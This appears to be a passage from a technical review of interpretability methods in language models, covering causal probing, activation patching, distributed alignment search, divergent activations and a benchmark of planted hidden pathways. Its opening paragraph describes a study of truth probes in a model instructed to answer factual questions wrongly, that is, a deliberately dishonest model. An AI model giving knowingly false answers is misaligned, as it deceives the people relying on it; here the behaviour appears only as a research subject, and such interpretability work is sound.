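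Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found something close to this in Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model that they told to answer factual questions wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder to split a truth probe's direction into features, then removed some of them from the activations. Removing 16 features that mattered to both the probe and the output flipped the model's True or False answer on 13% of statements. Removing 16 that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The second set shifted the probe's reading much more than the first, with a relative shift of 0.24 against 0.05. On held-out statements the difference in flips was smaller, at 12% for the first set and 8.5% for the second, so the second set had some effect on the output too.

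An edit may instead change the output by a route unrelated to the concept. A plural verb after "the boy and the dog" suggests that the two nouns belong together, so a probe trained on complete sentences might infer part of the tree from the verb. Gradient descent could then change the vector at the gap to encode a plural verb, and the model would predict "were" without grouping the nouns any differently. Nobody has shown that this happened in BERT, but a probe meant to detect a decision can instead detect a forthcoming word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained probes to read a model's final answer while it was still reasoning. Just before the model wrote that answer in its conclusion, the probe was right 86% of the time. Just before the model first named a wrong candidate, accuracy was 22%, close to the 19% expected by chance, while a probe for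 the next name was right 97% of the time. In another model on a different task, the final answer was easier to read than the next name, so each case has to be tested for this confusion.

Word position could be another such route. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) considers whether edits to GPT-OSS, an open language model from OpenAI, work by changing words' positions in a sequence rather than their places in an abstract structure. Edits could also change the output through a hidden pathway.

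Finally, an edit may change the concept as the model uses it. The rest of the network would then process the edited vectors much as it processes vectors from a real sentence with the requested structure. Other outputs that depend on the structure, such as the answer to "Who fell?", should change too.

Tucker and colleagues give two reasons why their edits differ from adversarial attacks. They look for edits that change the model's output as well as the probe's, and they choose between two correct readings, whereas an attacker aims for a wrong answer. Because both readings are correct, the requested structure is legitimate, but the edited vector may not represent it. For example, changing "were" to "was" in the output produces acceptable English whether or not the model has regrouped the nouns.

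### A vector without a true label

A person can label an altered digit but not an edited activation vector. Reading the original sentence does not help, because it allows both grammatical structures. Browne and Swift suggest that whether a hidden unit means "whiskers" depends on how reliably it correlates with whiskers. One can measure that correlation on real images, but an edited vector has no corresponding input to check it against.

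Researchers need evidence for the label that comes from outside both the probe and the downstream network. If the label were defined as the probe's output, no edit could ever make the probe wrong. Defining it by the downstream network's behavior would likewise rule out errors by the network, and every change in output would count as a change of concept. Each available substitute for outside evidence answers only part of the question.

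### Redundant copies of the same structure

Another explanation for the question-answering model's unchanged answers is that, as in the toy example, two coordinates may carry the same information, with the probe learning to use one and the downstream network the other. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, tested for such copies by splitting each 768-coordinate vector into halves and estimating how much information each half contains about a word's depth in the tree. In a question-answering model, the halves contained 2.7 and 2.8 nats (a unit of information). The whole vector also contained 2.8 nats, compared with the roughly 5.5 it would have contained if the information in the halves did not overlap.

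Their remedy is a dropout probe. In each training batch, the program hides a random share of the coordinates from the probe, so a probe that relied on a single copy would often fail. In the toy example, the probe would learn to average the two coordinates, and the edit would end at (1.73, 1.73), the vector the real sentence gives.

Dropout changed the result for question answering. The new test included prompts such as "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?". At layer 2, switching the requested structure moved the answer's probability by at most 2% with an ordinary distance probe and by roughly 20% with a probe trained with dropout, which hid half its inputs. The first study's negative result is therefore weak evidence that such models ignore syntax. The two studies are not exactly comparable, because the second used a smaller BERT and trained its probes for longer. The effect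 was also smaller on the two kinds of sentence from the first study than on this new kind, though dropout still increased it.

In two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, even edits made with dropout probes never changed the outputs by more than 1%. Both models also gave the same verdict on every ambiguous prompt, so the test may have had little chance of detecting an effect. A null result is more informative when researchers have shown that the edit could have worked. Han and colleagues set such a check for their own steering experiment, but the experiment failed it, so they drew no conclusion about causes.

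Dropout made the probes worse at predicting trees but made the edits more effective. Other results also suggest that accuracy is a poor guide to which probe to edit with. In *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) edited GPT-2 using three probes for partly built trees. Edits with the probe that best predicted the next step in building a tree did not change the model's predictions as expected. Edits with another probe did, and at layer 2 they made the matching continuation about eight times as likely on average. The paper also gives this gain as 3 nats, which would be a factor of 20, and describes the effects as small in absolute terms. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) found that across 32 language models, the accuracy of syntactic probes did not predict how well a model distinguished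 grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Even on the one link in the tree that should determine the answer, the probe and the model both succeeded or both failed in only 40% to 60% of cases.

Editing with a dropout probe can also cause trouble, because it changes every copy of the information that the probe detects, including copies the network never uses. A larger change has more chances to affect the output by an unrelated route, so a bigger effect isn't necessarily better. Tucker and colleagues have stronger evidence from 288 questions with a single correct answer, such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?", where "was" rules out the keys. Editing the vectors towards the correct tree improved the answers, usually more with dropout. An edit unrelated to structure would be unlikely to improve them. But the probes with the most dropout did worse when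 the search pushed their loss to its lowest values, and Tucker and colleagues suspect that those vectors had left the natural distribution.

### Checking with a second probe

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, use a separate validation probe to judge each edit. They trained it on different sentences from the probe that guided the edit. In "The boy with the keys ___ the door", they changed whether BERT's vector represented the subject, "boy", as singular or plural. Completeness is the probability that the validation probe then gives to the requested value. Selectivity measures how little its reading of "keys" changes, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability combines completeness C and selectivity S:

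$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}$$

The table gives the results at BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

| Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step (FGSM) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Reflection across linear boundaries (AlterRep) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Linear removal of the concept (INLP) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

Canby and colleagues made their gradient edits with standard adversarial attacks on a probe, limiting how far each coordinate could move. These edits were the most reliable method in layers 1 to 9, while AlterRep was best in layers 10 to 12. This favors Tucker's method more than the table suggests, since its clearest effects were in earlier and middle layers. However, the gradient edits damaged BERT's grammar most when they were stronger than the most reliable setting, and these stronger edits were much less selective.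 *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that after a gradient edit, one may not be able to tell whether a change in behavior reflects the model's use of the concept or collateral damage.

Two probes can also make the same mistake. According to *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), structural probes are more likely to link two words that are close together, so a second probe of the same type may support an edit for the same bad reason as the first. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that probes gave some weight to other features even in a setting designed to help them learn only the concept. Training the probes on separate sentences does not remove an error that both sets tend to produce.

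A validation probe also measures what information is present, which can differ from what the network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors for the objects changed the answer, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the last layer, probes could read the count from these vectors, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

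### Comparing with real sentences

Grammar determines which outputs should change after an edit and which should stay the same, so the edit can be tested without relying on a probe. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) used sentences such as "The skater the officers love ___ happy". The gap is outside the relative clause "the officers love", so the verb should be "is". If an edit makes BERT treat the gap as inside the clause, "are" should become more likely. The same edit should have no effect when both nouns are singular or there is no relative clause.

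The AlterRep method finds eight directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside. It flips any of the vector's components along these directions that have the wrong sign, then multiplies all eight by four. At layer 7 of 12, moving the gap "inside" raised the probability of the wrong verb by 14 percentage points. Moving it "outside" lowered that probability by at most 2 points, but BERT rarely made the error to begin with. Where BERT originally preferred the wrong verb, the same edit lowered the probability by up to 16 points. The control sentences showed no significant change, and random directions did not produce the predicted pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on others, though less strongly.

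This pattern makes an unrelated route much less likely, because such a route would have to affect the verb only in the sentences where the clause boundary matters. However, the test measures only outputs, so it cannot establish that the intermediate computation is normal. It can also miss a concept that the network uses in a different form. Probes detected the clause boundary at every layer, but edits had the predicted effect only in the middle layers, and Ravfogel and colleagues caution that linear edits may fail in a nonlinear network.

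A more direct test would compare the edited vectors with vectors from a real sentence that has the requested structure. In the example of the boy and the dog, adding a comma produces such a sentence: "The woman saw the boy, and the dog ___ falling." If both sets of vectors lead to similar computations downstream, the edit has probably changed the structure as BERT uses it. The comma also changes the vectors, so some differences would not count against the edit. Other concepts require larger changes to the sentence. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) builds real counterfactual sentences instead of editing vectors, and notes that changing the gender of one noun can make the rest of a sentence ungrammatical.

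In *Intervention Lens*, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) come closest to recovering a label that a person can read. They encode a short biography as one vector, edit the gender it represents, and use another model, the decoder, to turn the result back into text. Readers identified the subject as male in 3% of one set of women's biographies, and in 82% after an edit from female to male. But the decoder produces ordinary text even when no ordinary text matches the edited vector. After an edit meant to erase gender, readers identified the subject as male in 66% of women's biographies, up from 11%. Because readers labelled the decoded text, their answers may reflect a gender that the decoder supplied and the vector no longer specified. Encoding the new text and measuring its distance from the edited vector would help detect such additions.

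## Interventions that leave the natural activation distribution

One can compare an edited vector directly with the vectors that the layer produces on real inputs, without decoding it into text. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for several common edits and asked when a difference matters. They call an edited vector divergent if it lies outside the natural activation distribution of the class it should represent. One risk is that the downstream network gives the expected output through a hidden pathway, one it never uses on real inputs.

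### Swapping coordinates

Researchers often use activation patching to test what a layer represents. They run a network on two inputs, a source and a target, and copy part of the source's activation vector into the target's. Both original vectors are natural, but the mixture may not be. In the edema example, copying the first coordinate of (3, 3) into (1, 1) gives (3, 1), which no X-ray produces.

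Grant and colleagues prove that such mixtures are hard to avoid. Suppose the natural vectors fill a disc with centre c and radius r. The source c + (r, 0) and the target c + (0, r) both lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from the source and the second from the target gives

$$z' = c + (r, r), \qquad \lVert z' - c \rVert = \sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = \sqrt{2}\, r$$

which is about 41% farther from the centre than any natural vector. This pair is an extreme case, but if the natural vectors cover the disc evenly, a swap between two random ones still leaves it about 9% of the time.

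The general proof identifies the convex sets that no swap can leave. Suppose we pick, for each coordinate, any value it takes somewhere in the natural set. We can start from a natural vector with the chosen first value, copy in the second value from another natural vector, then the third, until all are in place. If no swap ever leaves the set, it must contain every such combination. A convex set, which contains the line segment between any two of its points, must then be a box with sides parallel to the axes. The theorem treats each vector as either natural or not. Under a normal distribution every vector is possible, so a swap can produce a less likely vector but not an impossible one.

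Concepts seldom line up with single coordinates, so distributed alignment search (DAS) learns new axes before it swaps anything. The researcher writes down a simple causal model of the task, such as a program with a variable for which of two names comes first. DAS then looks for an invertible matrix A such that a few coordinates of Az represent that variable. The edit is

$$z' = A^{-1}\big[(I - D)\,A z_{\text{target}} + D\,A z_{\text{source}}\big]$$

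where D is a diagonal matrix with ones for the coordinates to copy and zeros elsewhere. The network's weights stay fixed while the program trains A:

$$\min_A\; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log p\big(c_k \mid x_k, z'_k\big)$$

Here c is the output the causal model predicts for the target input x when the variable is given its value from the source input. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new edits that produce c.

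Validity therefore depends on the network's output, as it did for loans, and no probe is involved. The objective has no distance or plausibility term, so any matrix that gives the right output satisfies it, regardless of how the network computes that output.

### Divergence in language models

Grant and colleagues measured three kinds of edit in Llama-based language models. The first, a mean-difference edit, adds the difference between the average vectors of two conditions. The second replaces a vector with a sparse autoencoder's approximate reconstruction of it. The third, Boundless DAS, is a version of distributed alignment search (DAS) that also learns how many coordinates to copy, and they tested it on a task about prices.

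The researchers mainly used the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one collection must move to turn it into another. By this measure, the edited vectors were farther from natural vectors than two sets of natural vectors were from each other in all three cases. The researchers also used nearest-neighbour and density measures like those used for loan applicants.

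These measurements show that divergence occurs, and the researchers claim no more than that. For the autoencoder, the divergence comes from the reconstruction, before anyone has edited a concept. Strong edits may move activations much further from the natural distribution, and the researchers note that some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15.

### Harmless divergence

Some directions make no difference to the next layer. If its weights are

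$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

then adding v = (1, 1) to the activation vector changes nothing, because Wv = 0 and so W(z + v) = Wz. Such directions form the null-space of W. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to the whole downstream network g and define the behavioural null-space as the changes v for which g(z + v) = g(z).

Divergence can also be harmless along a direction that the network uses. Suppose the two coordinates in the edema example rise together, but the downstream network uses only the sign of the second. Copying a second coordinate of 1 into (3, 3) gives the unnatural vector (3, 1), but the second coordinate is still positive, so the output doesn't change. The edit correctly indicates that only the sign matters.

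Whether a divergence is harmful depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. In slides for a talk on the paper, Grant and colleagues distinguish between claiming to have found "a" pathway that does something and claiming to have found "the" pathway that does it. An edit that works through a hidden pathway can support the first claim, since the network does contain that pathway, but it doesn't show that real inputs use it. Even a change in the null-space can matter to a claim about the parts of a computation. Adding (1, 1) in the example above leaves each sum unchanged but alters both products that make it up. A researcher may also edit along a supposedly ignored direction to check that the network ignores it.

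A counterfactual explanation for a loan applicant has to be plausible whatever the researcher is claiming, because nobody can act on advice to take on an impossible combination of traits. When editing a hidden layer, researchers first have to decide what the edit should establish, since that determines how natural it must be.

### A hidden pathway in four dimensions

Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which an edit gives the intended output for the wrong reason. The activation vector has four coordinates, the next layer has three units, and the score s is the sum of those units:

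$$\begin{aligned} u_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75\,z_1 + 0.25\,z_2 + 0.5\,z_4 - 0.5) \\ u_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2 - 0.5) \\ u_3 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2 - z_3 - z_4) \\ s &= u_1 + u_2 + u_3 \end{aligned}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A positive score means class A. Class A has two natural vectors, A1 and A2, and class B has two, B1 and B2. The class A vectors average (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the class B vectors average (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the mean-difference edit from B to A adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

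| State | Activation vector | Units in the next layer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B1 after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| B2 after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| Average of A1 and A2 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

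Both edits change the output to class A. For B1, the entire score comes from the third unit, which receives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5 but is inactive for all four natural vectors. This unit is a hidden pathway, and someone who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the edit had given the network what it normally uses to recognise class A.

For B2, the next layer's units take the same values as for A1, so all later layers behave as they would for a real class A input. But the edited vector is unnatural, and the first unit passes its threshold only because the fourth coordinate, which is nonzero only in class B, still contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from this edit that the first two coordinates alone caused the change. Both edited vectors lie 0.87 from the nearest natural vector, so distance alone does not distinguish the one that activates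 a hidden pathway from the one that does not.

### Projection onto the convex hull

As a check, Grant and colleagues project the edited vectors onto the convex hull of class A, the set of all weighted averages of its natural vectors. Here the hull is the line segment between A1 and A2, and the point on it nearest to either edited vector is the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). At that point the third unit is inactive and the score is 0, so the network no longer outputs A. They take this to confirm that the output originally changed because the edited vectors had left the natural distribution.

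The inference does not hold, because the midpoint is the average of two natural class A vectors and the network does not assign it to class A either. Every point on the segment has the form (t, 1 − t, 1, 0), with the score

$$s(t) = \begin{cases} 0.5 - t & \text{if } t \leq 0.5 \\ 0.5\,t - 0.25 & \text{if } t > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

This is positive everywhere except at t = 0.5, so the projection lands on the only point of the hull that fails. The projection also cancels the edit of B2, which activated no hidden pathway. Switching off the third unit is a better test in this network. It lowers the edited B1's score from 0.5 to 0 and leaves the edited B2's at 0.25.

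The diagnosis of B1 was therefore right, but the hull approximates the manifold poorly. It contains averages that no input produces, and the network may treat them quite differently from the vectors that were averaged.

### Changes that appear in another context

An edit can also look harmless because nobody has tried it in the right context. Grant and colleagues add a final layer to their network that combines the three units, u₁ to u₃, with a number v that comes from the context:

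$$y_A = u_1 + u_2 + 0.5\,u_3, \qquad y_B = 0.25, \qquad y_C = u_3 + v - 1$$

The class with the largest value is the output, and A wins a tie with B. After the edit, B1 has u = (0, 0, 0.5), which gives 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and v − 0.5 for C. The output is A when v is at most 0.75 and C when v is higher. None of the natural vectors produces C until v exceeds 1.25. At v = 1, each natural vector still gets its own class, but the edited B1 gets C.

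A researcher who tested the edit only at v = 0 would see only the intended output. The paper calls this a dormant behavioural change. It recommends testing edits in varied contexts and reporting any divergence outside the null-space, but no experiment can cover every context. The paper also leaves open how to recognise harmful divergence in general. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) has since tested several methods for doing so.

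### How common are such illusions?

Two years earlier, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had shown how DAS itself could find a hidden pathway. If DAS copies along a single direction v of length 1, the edit is

$$z' = z_{\text{target}} + (v \cdot z_{\text{source}} - v \cdot z_{\text{target}})\, v$$

Patching along a direction v changes the output only if the source and target activations differ along v and the network responds to movement along v. These properties can come from two unrelated directions: a disconnected direction, which varies with the concept but has no effect downstream, and a dormant direction, which can affect the output but hardly varies on real inputs. If v is the sum of the two, the variation in the disconnected direction determines how far the patch moves the activation along the dormant one.

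Their toy network turns a number x into the vector (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, so its output is x. Let the target be x = 1 and the source x = 5. Copying the third coordinate from source to target gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Copying along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5. The third coordinate still has the target's value after this second edit, and the change in output comes from the second coordinate, which is 0 for every real input. Neither edited vector is natural, since the first and third coordinates are always equal on real inputs. The second edit is the misleading one, yet its vector is closer to the natural vectors, at a distance of 2.4 compared with 2.8 for the first.

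Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small, using the sentences about Mary, John and the store. Earlier work by others had found that the model passes on the order of the names through its residual stream, a running sum that each layer reads and adds to. The MLP in layer 8, a block of 3,072 hidden units, seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for name order in the residual stream and another in the MLP. They then measured the percentage by which an edit reduced the model's preference for the correct name, in log-odds. A reduction of more than 100% means that the preference reverses on average.

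| What the edit replaces | Reduction in preference | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP vector | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the MLP, most of the effect disappears when the edit omits the part of the direction that the block's output weights map to zero. In the residual stream, most of the effect remains when the edit omits the part that doesn't affect the three attention heads that mainly copy the name. Makelov and colleagues also found misleading directions for factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL.

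The researchers expect the illusion to be common. An MLP between two parts of a model receives the information passing between them, so some direction in its hidden layer will vary with that information even if the MLP has no role in the task. Another hidden direction can affect the later part through the MLP's output weights. Combining the two directions gives an edit that seems to work. The researchers found such a combined direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

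In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) agree that this geometry is common but reject the word "illusion". The test for an illusion removes the part of a direction that the next weights map to zero. They show that this test also classifies the third coordinate of the toy network as an illusion, although that coordinate clearly carries the signal. The removal reduces the direction (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2), and copying along this remainder moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect.

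This figure depends on the length of the remainder. Copying is defined for directions of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length restores the output of 5. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the loss larger, but the arithmetic shows that it makes the loss smaller. Their conclusion about the toy network still holds, because the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect without rescaling and 100% with it, so neither version of the test distinguishes it. The toy network's output is a single weighted sum, so it depends on only one direction. The MLP in GPT-2 outputs 768 numbers, so the test can be informative for that model.

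Their other objections concern the experiments. They consider changing 4.2% of predictions a failure to find anything, since DAS reached about 85% in their own study of another model. The log-odds measure can also exaggerate an effect. If a model's probability for the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference drops by about half but the prediction stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so three shifts of this size would change the answer. The reply has a stronger case on factual recall, because each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts, whereas the name experiment used new names and sentence templates for testing.

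Patching the whole MLP vector gives better evidence than the disputed test, because it inserts a vector that the MLP really produces on the source sentence. The model then becomes slightly more confident in the original name, so natural variation in that block does not carry name order to the output in the way the DAS edit suggests. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge another reading, in which the MLP contains two meaningful directions whose effects normally cancel. They consider it less likely, partly because of the result with random weights, and acknowledge that the true explanation has no settled definition. Much of the disagreement is again about the difference between finding a pathway and finding the pathway that real sentences use. Wu and colleagues count a latent route as a discovery about the network, and it can be one even if real sentences do not use it. Two tasks are too few to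 estimate how many published DAS results depend on such routes.

### Training edits to resemble natural vectors

Grant and colleagues try to reduce the risk by adding a plausibility term to DAS. If an edit should produce a state with certain variable values, they collect natural vectors from inputs that already have those values and average them. The result is the counterfactual latent (CL) vector, and the CL loss penalises distance from it:

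$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \frac{1}{2}\lVert z' - z_{CL}\rVert_2^2 - \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{z' \cdot z_{CL}}{\lVert z'\rVert_2\, \lVert z_{CL}\rVert_2}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{CL} + \mathcal{L}_{DAS}$$

The weight ε sets the strength of the new term. In the price task, for each edit, the researchers generated an input with the required values. Small values of ε moved the edited vectors closer to the natural ones without reducing accuracy.

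They studied the loss more closely in a simulated layer with 18 coordinates. Two of these determine which of ten classes a vector is in, and the other 16 are noise. A modified CL loss compares vectors only along the directions that the learned matrix assigns to the variables. The earth mover's distance along the two causal features was 0.032 with DAS trained on the output alone and 0.007 with the CL loss alone. Accuracy on held-out classes was similar, at 0.997 and 0.9988 respectively.

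The researchers kept the output-trained matrix with the best accuracy and the CL-trained matrix with the smallest distance, which may explain part of the gap in distance. Still, the CL loss reached this accuracy without using the network's output during training. The classes here form compact clusters, so an average is a sensible target. But in the four-coordinate example, the CL vector for class A would be (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network does not assign to class A.

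To test transfer, the researchers trained separate networks on four widely spaced classes and four closely spaced ones, then used the matrix learned for one group to edit vectors from the other. The CL loss did better than training on the output alone. Across 30 trained matrices, accuracy was about 3.4 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in the earth mover's distance during training, and differences in distance accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy. The 30 runs included different training methods, so other differences between the methods may explain part of the relationship.

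Grant and colleagues caution that smaller divergence does not rule out hidden pathways. In their four-coordinate network, for example, both natural vectors of class A lie exactly at the threshold of the third unit. The vector (1, 0, 1, −0.01) is only 0.01 away from A1 but activates the third unit, and a later layer with a large enough weight on that unit could turn the small activation into a different output.

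## Planted pathways: does distance from natural activations reveal a bad edit?

In the four-coordinate network, a vector only 0.01 from a natural one could activate a hidden pathway. Distance might still be a useful guide in real language models, but nobody knows which successful edits in those models worked through a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen therefore added hidden pathways to language models, then checked which edits depended on them.

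### Units that no test sentence activates

The experiments used GPT-2 small, two sizes of Pythia (a family of open research models) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The two main tasks were agreement, where the model continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is", and gender, where it continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". An edit changes one hidden vector and succeeds if the model then gives the answer that fits a paired sentence with the other number or gender. The logit difference (LD) is the model's score for one answer minus its score for the other, so its sign determines which answer the model gives.

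A planted unit sits in a layer after the edited one and computes

$$a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot \tilde x - b), \qquad b = \max_{x \in \mathcal{D}} u \cdot \tilde x + \delta$$

Here x̃ is the input to that later layer's MLP, u is a chosen direction, and 𝒟 is the set of benchmark prompts. The threshold b is above every reading those prompts produce, so the unit outputs zero on all of them. The gap δ is between 0.05 and 0.8 standard deviations of the readings.

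Suppose the readings have a standard deviation of 1 and never exceed 3, and the threshold is 3.5. An edit that pushes the reading to 4.5 makes the unit output 1. Liu and Chen set the strength of each unit so that exceeding the threshold by one standard deviation shifts the logit difference by about 3. If the edit alone would leave the difference at −1, which favours "he", the planted unit could raise it to about 2, and the model would answer "she". Switching the unit off brings back "he". Liu and Chen call such an edit a wrong-mechanism success.

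A weaker label, "pathway-dominated", applies when the planted units supply more than half of the final margin. If the edit alone produced a margin of 0.5 and the units raised it to 2, the edit would be pathway-dominated, but the answer would be the same without the units.

Each configuration with pathways had 24 planted units. Half of them read from directions along which natural activations vary a lot, so an edit can activate these units by moving too far along those directions. The other half read from directions along which natural activations hardly vary, like the dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues described. The four families differ in where the units send their output.

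| Family | Where the output goes | What is unnatural downstream |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | New units | Units that are normally off become active |
| Hijack | One existing unit | That unit leaves its natural range |
| Distributed | 64 existing units | Some of them leave their natural range |
| In-range | 128 existing units, each held within its natural range | Only the combination of values |

Liu and Chen made 1,405,500 edits across 928 configurations. Some edits replaced the whole vector with one from the paired sentence. Others added the average difference between the two classes, at up to five times its normal strength. The rest used distributed alignment search (DAS).

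### Distance among successful edits

Two of the distances they tested compare the edited vector with nearby natural vectors. The nearest-neighbour distance is the edited vector's distance from the closest natural vector. The local-PCA distance is its distance from a flat surface fitted to the 30 closest natural vectors. In the edema example, suppose natural vectors lie along the diagonal from (1, 1) to (3, 3). The vector (3, 1) is 1.41 from that line. The vector (5, 5) lies on the line's extension, so its local-PCA distance is zero, although its nearest natural neighbour is 2.83 away.

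AUROC here is the chance that a random wrong-mechanism success lies farther from natural activations than a random genuine success. Suppose two wrong-mechanism successes lie at distances 2 and 4, and three genuine ones at 3, 5 and 6. The wrong-mechanism edit is farther away in only one of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.17. If distance carried no information, the AUROC would be 0.5. When it is below 0.5, the bad edits tend to be closer to natural activations, and discarding the most distant edits would mostly remove good ones.

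On the gender task, both distances had an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and family. On the agreement task, their AUROC was 0.20 to 0.47 in GPT-2 and Qwen and 0.47 to 0.62 in the Pythia models. Mahalanobis distance was inconsistent, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.82 in GPT-2 but 0.28 to 0.50 in Qwen.

Distance looks more informative when failed edits are included, because many of them are weak edits that change nothing, lie close to natural vectors and activate no pathway. Across all edits, the nearest-neighbour and local-PCA distances scored between 0.53 and 0.84 at identifying the pathway-dominated ones. Liu and Chen suggest that, among successful edits, a planted pathway lets a small, typical-looking edit change the answer, while a genuine success often requires a larger one.

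The exact figures depend on the mix of edits. Average differences at five times their normal strength can produce genuine successes far from any natural vector, so a benchmark limited to normal strengths might not show the same reversal. The evidence that distance fails to identify bad edits is stronger than the evidence that bad edits are generally closer to natural activations.

No distance measured at the edited layer can show whether an edit succeeds for the wrong reason. Switching the planted units on or off can change whether it does, but the edited vector and the natural vectors at that layer stay the same, and so does the distance between them.

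Grant and colleagues had proposed a check that also uses the output. It takes the part of the edited vector that sticks out from the local surface, adds it to other natural vectors, and tests whether the output changes. When Liu and Chen set thresholds to catch 90% of the bad edits in a small synthetic network, this check wrongly flagged 4% of harmless null-space changes, while the distances flagged at least 93%. In the language models, however, the check's AUROC ranged from 0.23 to 0.87. In the edema example, the vector (5, 5) has no part that sticks out, so it would pass the check whatever the downstream network did with it.

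### Does the answer depend on unusual activity?

Liu and Chen's own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), examines the layers after the edit. It starts with natural prompts that lead to each answer and records the range of every later MLP unit, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. After an edit, the program notes the model's answer and repeats the run. This time, it moves any unit outside the range for that answer to the nearest limit. It works layer by layer, so later layers receive the corrected values. The score is

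$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \mathrm{sign}(\mathrm{LD})\,(\mathrm{LD} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\operatorname{median}_{x \in \mathcal{D}} |\mathrm{LD}(x)|}$$

If the edit gives a logit difference of 2, the corrected run gives −1, and a typical natural margin is 2, the score is 3/2 = 1.5. The calculation does not require knowing where the planted units are.

In Grant and colleagues' four-coordinate network, this procedure would cancel the edit of B1, which relies on the third unit, and leave the edit of B2 unchanged.

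The table compares AUROCs among successful edits. "Visible" means the silent, hijack and distributed families, where single units behave unnaturally. The last column uses a variant of HPC that first projects each layer's activity onto a surface fitted to similar natural activity.

| Model and task | Local-PCA distance, visible | HPC, visible | HPC, in-range | HPC with projection, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
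| GPT-2, gender | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, agreement | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.50–0.54 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.59–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
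| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The good results on the visible families partly follow from the test's design. For the silent family, HPC switches off the planted units, which is almost how Liu and Chen define a wrong-mechanism success. They describe these families as a sanity check. Rerunning the model still helps, because activity can be unusual without affecting the answer. A simpler measure of how unusual the later activity is, with no rerun, scored between 0.57 and 0.94 on the same families.

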